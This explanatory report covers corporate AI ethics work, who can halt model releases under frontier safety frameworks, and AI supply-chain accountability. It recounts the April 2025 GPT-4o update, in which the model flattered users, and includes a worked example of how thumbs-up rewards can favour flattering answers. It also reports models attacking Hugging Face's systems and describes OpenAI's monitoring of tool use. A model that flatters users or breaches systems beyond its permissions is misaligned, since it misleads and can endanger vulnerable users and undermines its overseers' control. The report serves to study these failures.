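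Even a willing product team may refuse a change that conflicts with its plans. At one company, ethics staff wanted a new generative AI product to reject certain sensitive requests because people might misuse it. The product team considered answering those requests an exciting feature to sell. After some negotiation, the team kept the feature but accepted stricter limits in other parts of the system.

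### Launch deadlines and growth targets

Product teams often ask for ethical advice only after they have trained a model and the launch is close. By then, collecting better data or retraining the model would delay the launch. A filter is quicker to add, so the team adds one without fixing the cause of the problem. One company added a list of blocked terms so hurriedly before some public demonstrations that the list broke other systems.

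An applied scientist in Ahlawat and colleagues' study joined the work on an important product three months before its launch. The scientist's instructions included "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so a failure to organise its ethics work does not fully explain the problem.

But the same scientist thought product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several other ethics staff also saw their job as providing information, so ethics staff do not always want more authority.

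Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, could see why a product team would resent major suggestions late in a project. He thought most of the tension would disappear if the teams talked much earlier, when changing direction was still easy.

Growth targets also make it hard for responsible-AI staff to change products. Companies judge product teams by figures such as revenue, clicks and user numbers. A new feature may improve these within weeks, but a harm the team has prevented does not appear in them. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees often had to describe their work using such figures, even when these did not measure its purpose.

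James, an intern in Ali and colleagues' study, worked at a company whose income depended on keeping people on its platform. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by allowing harmful activity than by slowing it down. This required a convincing prediction, and he never saw anyone produce one. The company did not require equally strong evidence that continued growth was harmless.

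### Personal risk and lost relationships

An employee who raises a problem in a voluntary review may seem to be holding up colleagues by choice, whereas in a compulsory review they would be following a procedure. Those colleagues may need the launch for their promotions, and the employee may need their cooperation on the next project, so keeping quiet is often safer. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, said it was risky to call loudly for more caution because this was "not built into the process".

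Dave left a company after starting its work on AI ethics. He expected that if a serious problem emerged just before or after a launch, he would be the one to discover it and would have to become a whistleblower without protection. He also thought people in his position were often too junior to be responsible for telling a team to cancel a product.

The risk may be greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, thought people who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to this work. She felt she had to speak up, but also to stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

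When companies reorganise, staff can lose knowledge as well as trusted colleagues. James, who had three bosses in a three-month internship, could not find out what earlier employees had learned. Knowing this might have saved him from repeating their projects. His example is clear evidence of lost knowledge. Ali and colleagues infer that ethics staff also lost useful relationships, which seems likely, but they give no comparable example.

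Layoffs can also disrupt responsible-AI work. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight". At another company, a senior ethics employee lost their job, and a volunteer informally took on part of the work.

### What product managers say

Engineers and ethics staff often describe product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether to release a product and whether anyone has time to fix it. But the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed thought they could uphold standards that senior leaders had set, and did not feel free to impose their own. Smith and colleagues call this role a "guardrail".

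Some people assumed another team had already dealt with the ethical questions. Peter said he trusted his colleagues to have checked a product because so many teams had to approve it before its release. Jae said many people did not know what to test or how an AI feature might hurt somebody. Jae added that promotions depended on releasing products, so a company that stopped a launch without explaining what to do next would create a "disaster".

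In the survey, 77% of respondents said that they or their team had trouble knowing what "responsibility" meant in practice. This figure should be treated with some caution, because 27% said they had none of the listed difficulties. The two figures add up to 104%, so some respondents must have given both answers.

Respondents were most likely to have taken steps that required few resources. About 47% had taken steps to protect private data, 30% had tested for bias, and 14% had done red-teaming or similar tests. But only half described themselves as product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing, so many respondents may never have been in a position to test a model.

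The product managers' account may be self-serving, since it places responsibility with their bosses, but it fits what ethics staff say about incentives. A manager who wants to delay a launch may have no clear standard to cite and may lose a promotion by trying.

### "Someone else's job"

Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *Governing Ethical Gaps in Distributed AI Development*, argue that dividing up an AI project can leave some duties without an owner. They use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which groups an organisation's duties into four functions: setting policies, and identifying, measuring and dealing with risks. These duties apply to the whole project, but companies often divide the work among development, testing and cybersecurity teams. The four functions don't match these teams, so each team can do its own work properly and regard an unassigned duty as "someone else's job".

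In one example, a system turns out to discriminate. The testers say they did not build it, and the developers say their job was only to build a working model.

This example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Swaminathan and Danks draw. They claim that the division of work can make some duties *always* someone else's job, but here the testers could have compared error rates between groups, and the developers could have corrected the model. Their list of what each team does at each stage includes tests of performance and robustness but none for bias. Adding a bias test to the testers' duties would close the gap without merging any teams, while a single team with the same incomplete list could release the same discriminatory system. Swaminathan and Danks acknowledge that one coordinator for the whole project could prevent such gaps.

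Dividing the work between teams can itself help to cause harm. Suppose the security team deletes records of customers' ethnicity to protect their privacy. The testers can no longer compare the model's results across ethnic groups, so they report only its overall accuracy. The developers see a good score and release the model. Every team has done its job, but nobody has checked for discrimination. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees lacked demographic data and used language or postcode as a rough substitute.

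The interviews support the weaker claim that dividing the work makes a duty easier to overlook. Peter's trust in his colleagues is one example. Ali and colleagues also describe product teams that treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to pass all of it to ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model well enough to fix it. Having a specialist ethics team may have made this easier, because product teams had an obvious group to hand the work to.

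Swaminathan and Danks propose written agreements between teams on who does what, which standards apply and what happens if a team fails to meet them. This would address the problem in their example. But developers would oversee much of the measurement of their own model under the suggested division of work, and may not want to find faults in it. Swaminathan and Danks present no trial of the agreements, which they note require trust between the parties.

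### What helped, and how strong is the evidence?

Several people interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues worked at companies that required product teams to pass an ethics review before release. At one company, the review was voluntary at first, and staff had to go "banging on virtual doors" to find participants. With support from senior leaders, it later became compulsory, alongside checks on privacy, accessibility and security. Product teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms in advance.

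A few people in Ali and colleagues' study described compulsory assessments at the start of a project. If a product had a sensitive use, such as helping courts decide on bail, a committee had to approve it. Ali prefers such requirements to persuasion, but warns in the Stanford HAI article that product teams may tick the boxes for steps they are willing to take and avoid the difficult questions.

Legal requirements were especially effective. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any objection from executives. But compliance can take time away from other work. Another interviewee's team had studied how to explain AI decisions to users until it had to concentrate on compliance. The interviewee felt that the team's work now served the company more than those users.

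Placing ethics staff inside product teams has had mixed results. Rakova and colleagues found that a few organisations had begun to do this, and interviewees thought it helped. At a company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, however, each project differed in how early ethics staff joined and what information and resources they received. Working alongside engineers also does not help much if ethics staff lack access to the product. At one company, they had to write their own programs to collect a product's outputs because the product team had not provided a suitable way to test it.

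Executive sponsors helped by paying for staff and supporting them in disputes with product teams. In Smith and colleagues' survey, people whose leaders were committed to responsible AI had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of reporting each of eight responsible practices. People at companies with a generative AI policy had 14.4 times the odds of reporting red-teaming or similar tests, which was the largest association.

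Smith and colleagues describe this as making some practices "up to fourteen times more likely", but the figure of 14.4 is a ratio of odds, not likelihoods. If 5% of people without a policy do such tests, their odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of 0.76, or a likelihood of 43%. This is still a large difference, but it is less than nine times as likely.

The survey also doesn't show that the policy caused the testing. The same people reported both, and a company may both write a policy and test its models because it takes safety seriously. The survey relied on what people said they did and didn't measure whether fewer users came to harm.

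Expert opinion favours a combination of these measures. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, 11 of the 12 experts on a panel supported managing responsible AI through a central team, with some responsibility in each business unit. According to the article, a central team without clear decision-making powers will have responsibility but no authority. This agrees with the interviews, but the panel did not compare companies that had tried different arrangements.

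Such comparisons are rare. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies count how often they approve a product change that exceeds the limit on a bias test. If that number fell after a review became compulsory, but did not fall for similar products without a review, that would be much better evidence that the review had changed the products.

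## Who can stop a release?

At OpenAI, the chief executive can release a model against the advice of the company's safety group, although the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with the officer who runs its safety policy, while Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function". The companies set out these powers in frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing their strongest models for catastrophic risks such as biological attacks and deciding how to respond. Stopping a model that is biased or emotionally harmful depends on other checks, which failed in April 2025 to stop an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

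### Who decides under the frameworks?

Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, still assesses the same three kinds of risk.

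| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Who tests | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Staff who are experts in each risk | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
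| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, and usually some outside experts | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board and a separate trust must approve in some cases | Unclear |

OpenAI first runs automated tests on each new frontier model. Testers use a version that almost never refuses a request, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. They then compare the results with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without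 human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards, or it can recommend release. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The framework states that leadership can decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

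A board committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chaired the committee in April 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer on it. OpenAI had not named the members of the advisory group. The board committee is therefore the more independent check, but it must learn about a problem in time to act. In the "three lines of defence" that Barrett and colleagues recommend, the people who check the work report to the board, whereas OpenAI's advisory group makes its recommendations to the executive who appoints it.

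Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to stopping releases automatically. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive explaining that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

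Under the current policy, Anthropic's experts write a risk report every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models and some that it uses only internally. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. The procedure does not cover what happens if the two disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

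They must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same risk. This exception is sensible because executives under commercial pressure may find the argument tempting, and every company in a race can use it at the same time.

Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that if one company stops alone, the least careful developers may set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Whether this is better than the old promise depends partly on how far one trusts Anthropic to judge where it stands against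 competitors. A fixed trigger can force a company to stop when stopping does no good, but it also takes the decision away from executives when they have the most to lose by stopping.

At Google DeepMind, tests give an early warning when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. If it reaches that level, staff add protections and write a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company then releases the model only if the governance function agrees. That function may consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and less protected, which is another marginal-risk argument. The framework covers governance in a single paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. It doesn't specify whom an employee would need to convince that a model was dangerous. An outside analysis,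 *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section "thin" and notes that the company relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

The people who decide on releases also have some control over the rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes recommendations on changes to the framework and the leadership decides, as with other decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust.

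### What happened when a model became too dangerous

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest rules for the first time. Its models had recently attacked Hugging Face's computer systems, and early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. These rules required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needed.

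OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra also stopped until staff could move them to more secure computers. Some training and testing continued on computers that already met the new requirements.

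It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework required. OpenAI could argue that Astra had not yet definitely reached the Critical level, and that the new requirements were the missing safeguards. But in 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In mid-August 2026, when Astra might already have reached it, OpenAI had not yet made the update.

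On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. It could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). A Critical rating therefore sets a condition on release but doesn't ban it. OpenAI acknowledged that the protections would prevent some businesses and government agencies from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

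The episode also led OpenAI to give some staff a new power to stop work. The company now monitors tests and reinforcement learning in which its most capable models use tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, and they don't need the chief executive's agreement first.

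This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. OpenAI had not applied it to the model that attacked Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The power to pause a model is of little use if the monitoring that would detect a problem is not running.

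### Can bias, privacy or emotional harm block a release?

None of the three frameworks treats ordinary bias, loss of privacy or emotional harm as a reason to stop a release. All three companies acknowledge other risks but handle them outside these frameworks. Anthropic, for example, points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

OpenAI's criteria show why these harms rarely qualify. The company tracks a risk under its framework only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "New" means nobody could have caused the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.

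If a model gave worse advice to people who write in a dialect, the criteria would exclude that harm even if it affected millions of customers. The harm is plausible and measurable, but it would rarely kill anyone, people have long received unequal advice from banks and officials, and a company could correct the model later.

Emotional harm is a closer case. In 2025 OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Many of them would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT had made even 1% of them gravely ill, those 5,600 people would be enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Such harm is more likely to fail the requirement of being immediate or impossible to remedy than the severity test, because it usually develops over weeks of conversation. A harm that builds up slowly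 among hundreds of millions of users can therefore fall outside the framework even if the total is very large.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in version 2, published on 15 April 2025. It said it would deal with persuasion through other policies and investigations of misuse. It also conducts its research on bias and emotional well-being outside the framework.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet new legal duties. It again covers manipulation, such as interference in elections, but in a limited way. OpenAI has no developed test for this risk before release and expects to control it mostly by monitoring afterwards. For decisions about deployment, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls "the foundation" of its approach.

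Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation, but classifies it as misuse, where someone deliberately uses the model to do harm. To meet the threshold, a model must substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that flatters a lonely customer into a bad decision would probably not qualify, because nobody has misused it.

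Other company rules can still block a release over these harms. WIRED reported that Google put every project through a privacy review. OpenAI counts privacy among the safety subjects it tests extensively. In May 2025, after the GPT-4o update, it also promised to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to stop a launch.

### How a flattering answer can win

In early 2025, most ChatGPT users got GPT-4o by default. OpenAI had changed the model's personality and helpfulness several times through further post-training. In the reinforcement-learning part, the model writes several answers to a question, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

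For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each ChatGPT answer. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

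Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to spend her savings on a café that serves soggy cereal. An honest answer points out the risks. It scores 8 on the primary signal but only 3 on the thumbs signal, because people dislike discouraging news. A flattering answer calls the idea brilliant and scores 5 and 9. The total reward is an average of the two scores, weighted by how much each signal counts:

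| Weight of the thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 6.6 |

With a weight of 20%, the honest answer's total is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0. The flattering answer scores higher once the weight exceeds one third, even though neither answer has changed. Training then makes flattering answers more common across a very large number of questions, without anyone telling the model to flatter.

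The example also shows why testing each change separately may miss a problem. Suppose two changes each move 20% of the weight to a signal that favours agreeable answers. The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the agreeable answer scores higher after both. OpenAI had tested its changes individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. It thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have made flattery worse in some cases, though it found no evidence of a broad effect.

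### Why none of the checks stopped the update

OpenAI put the finished model through several checks, starting with automated tests of its mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The test results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it.

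OpenAI also ran safety tests, some of which could block a launch. These mostly measured whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. Staff also checked its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track its progress than to stop a release. Sycophancy doesn't require a malicious user, because the model can give a pleasing but bad answer to an ordinary question asked in good faith.

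The Preparedness Framework, whose second version was ten days old, was unlikely to help. It covers a minor update only if the model's abilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly, and the danger here came from how the model behaved.

Next, OpenAI ran an A/B test of several candidate versions with a small number of users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. These results come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

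But this was weak evidence that HH was good for users. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The update had already trained the model on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, that bias affects both the training and the test, so a good test result doesn't rule out the problem. The daily use figures are also ambiguous, since people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have become dependent on it.

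Experienced staff also tried the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI and the New York Times differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

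Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. Some staff would then have identified the problem quite precisely, while the people deciding on the launch received only a vague impression of it. This is hard to settle from outside, because the investigation relies partly on anonymous employees and OpenAI has an interest in making the warning sound less specific.

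OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was still separate from the release process. The company's researchers, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But it was a good reason to be careful about treating more frequent use as a sign of success, as the product team did when it measured its updates.

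Alignment researchers had described the danger well before 2023. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace a warning about "sycophant models" to 2021, and report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's staff had dealt with related problems in 2020, when the company supplied a language model to Replika, an app on which many users fell in love with artificial companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model's answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found some of them disturbing. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

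### The decision and the rollback

OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the doubts of some of its testers. It released the update because the people who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. A week later, the company said this had been "the wrong call".

The decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Testers often dislike something about a new version, and a company that stopped every update for this reason would release very little. But at worst, a few more days of checking would have delayed an improvement in personality and some other features, whereas by releasing the update OpenAI risked giving a worse model to hundreds of millions of people.

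Neither account names the person who made the choice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, while OpenAI writes only that "we decided". The Model Behavior team's job was to judge the model's tone, but it evidently could not stop the release on its own. Nobody with that authority acted on what the team had found.

Users noticed the flattery almost at once. When one jokingly asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

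The rollback restored the previous version, GG, which OpenAI had released in March. GG was less sycophantic than the version that had embarrassed the company, but Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

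Some users were already in trouble. In March, Altman had received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. He asked colleagues to look into it. But the team that investigated misuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, not yet for signs of distress or self-harm.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are better evidence that OpenAI was not looking for a serious type of harm than that ChatGPT caused the crises, because an investigation of this kind cannot establish how many people would have become ill anyway. The cases also can't be attributed to the April update, which lasted only a few days.

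### What has changed since?

OpenAI promised to formally consider personality, reliability, deception and false statements before each launch, and to stop a launch over problems in any of these areas even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give testers' opinions more weight, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a new version before the usual release.

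GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October. They found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, but still poor at noticing a harmful pattern over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though it still responded badly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

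These comparisons support OpenAI's claim that it made its models safer. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the new launch rules, since OpenAI had also changed its training and faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal in the attached memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

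OpenAI's October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, shows that the company was still testing for these harms. It includes two sets of mental health tests, one of which uses simulated users, and a test of whether the models deceive people. These tests are a clear advance on April 2025, but published scores don't show whether a bad result would stop a launch. The best evidence that it would be an example of OpenAI delaying a popular model because of its personality.

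### When everybody approves

The GPT-4o case suggests giving the people who notice a problem a formal say, but Meta's rules for its chatbots show that this may not be enough. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, and so had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages allowing these conversations were mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

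Here several groups reviewed the rule and it still passed. The document ran to more than 200 pages, so some approvers may never have considered that passage carefully. Each group may also have assumed that another had done so, much as the product manager Peter trusted his colleagues' approvals. Or they may have read the passage and agreed with it. Making one named person answer for the rules on children might prevent careless reading, but if the reviewers agreed with the passage, the company needed someone who did not share their assumptions.

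The approvers Reuters listed all worked at Meta, including the policy staff, and none represented a regulator or children's organisation. Meta changed the rule only after journalists obtained it.

### Can outsiders stop a release?

Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers a limited part in its decisions, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of a risk report and publish their comments on it. Anthropic must arrange a review if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also request a review. It must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

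OpenAI's framework gives outside experts a similar role. They may test a model or its safeguards, or give the Safety Advisory Group an independent opinion that becomes part of the evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave independent evaluators more access in late 2026. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

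Anthropic compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. METR is a non-profit that exerts pressure mainly through what it publishes. A company may still hesitate to release a model if it knows that a critical report will follow.

An evaluator with this kind of access might have seen the Model Behavior team's discussion of sycophancy in April 2025. But the evaluator could have affected the release only if sycophancy had been within the agreed scope and the evaluator had persuaded someone with authority before Thursday's launch.

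## Who is responsible when one company makes the model and another the product?

Usually neither company can make the product safe alone. The model's developer can retrain it but knows little about the people who will use each product. The company that builds the product knows its users but can't retrain the model or inspect its training data. Guidance from 2025 assigns each safety task to whoever has the information and ability to do it. This works well when a harm has one clear cause, but less well when both companies could act or when the harm comes from how their software fits together.

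### What each company can see and change

The organisations that contribute to an AI product form a supply chain. A model developer trains the model, and a cloud host runs it and sells access over the internet. An application builder adds instructions, data, filters and tools. Another organisation may use the finished product with its own staff or customers. One company can have several of these roles, like the bank in the earlier example, which both builds and uses its assistant.

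| | Usually sees | Can change | Rarely sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data and test results | The model and the rules for using it | Each product's purpose and users |
| Cloud host | Its direct customers and how much they use the model | Access, prices and contract terms | What happens to an answer afterwards |
| Application builder | Its own instructions, data and tools | All of these, and often the choice of model | How the developer trained the model |
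| Organisation using the product | Its customers and their complaints | Who uses the product, for what, and with what human checks | Most of the software |

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those businesses deal with, but little beyond that. For example, some universities have bought exam-monitoring software that contains Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition worked badly on darker faces, the software would have the same fault. A university might notice that the software flagged more dark-skinned students without knowing that Amazon was involved.

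Cobbe and colleagues argue that this makes risk assessment difficult or even impossible, because an assessor needs to know both how a system was made and how people will use it. They conclude that laws and policies based on managing risk are arguably unsuitable for these chains. Their reasons don't support a conclusion that strong, since the two companies could share what they know. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers should ask new customers how they plan to use a model, much as banks have to check new clients.

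*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes, however, that suppliers often keep information about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may also not know that they have created a risk.

Customers often have little power to demand more. A large provider depends little on any one customer, but the customer may be unable to run its product without the provider. The provider can therefore offer a standard contract that denies responsibility for what happens and lets it change or withdraw the model at will. A bank that tested its assistant in March may be running it on a different model in April, and may lack the staff to test it again.

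### How engineers pass ethical duties along

Programmers have divided large programs into modules since the 1970s. Modules are self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that this way of working affects what engineers feel responsible for. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects across four continents. The interviewees generally accepted that AI could do harm, but thought preventing it was a job for someone else in the supply chain.

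At the top of the chain, a university researcher had developed a general method for improving machine-learning models and was pleased that its uses were "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked about worrying uses, he could think only of ways people might abuse any machine learning. Another interviewee compared his work to making the machinery that makes pipes. He said he "didn't make the gun" if a customer turned a pipe into a gun barrel.

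An engineer working between the developers of the underlying software and the client had built a demonstration of machine translation from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for that software, because other people had written it. He also did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations. He believed that the next engineer would know about bias and that the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible.

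Yet engineers near the bottom did not necessarily accept this responsibility either. The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers knew who they were, and his company vetted them. But he was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Some of these engineers had a better excuse than others. Someone who publishes a general mathematical method can't check every use of it, whereas the translation engineer could have tested his own demonstration for bias. Widder and Nafus explain convincingly how both come to say that harm is not their job, but the interviews can't show whether the next person in the chain dealt with the harm. The study also has no comparison group of engineers who work without modules, and they acknowledge that the pursuit of profit contributes too. They finished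 it before ChatGPT was released, so it provides little evidence about products that depend on today's foundation models.

A few interviewees did prevent harm without controlling the whole chain. One team removed parts of its face-detection software that would have made it easy to identify whose face was in a picture. Others could still build a system that did this, but it would take more work. An engineer at another company watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. She realised that the client's proposed system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept postponing the project until the client gave up.

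Widder and Nafus propose three remedies. Companies could keep their modules but add what they learn to a model card that travels with the model. They could also put ethical duties into contracts, with customers routinely questioning their suppliers. The most radical option is to stop making modules for general use and build each system with the people it will affect. One such project, a patient form for community health workers in North Carolina, took 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of fortnightly ones. Few companies would spend that long on every product. Contracts seem more practical, but as Cobbe and colleagues point out, small customers usually have to accept a large provider's terms.

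### Is safety a property of the model?

The engineers at the top of the chain thought that harm depended on how others used their work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

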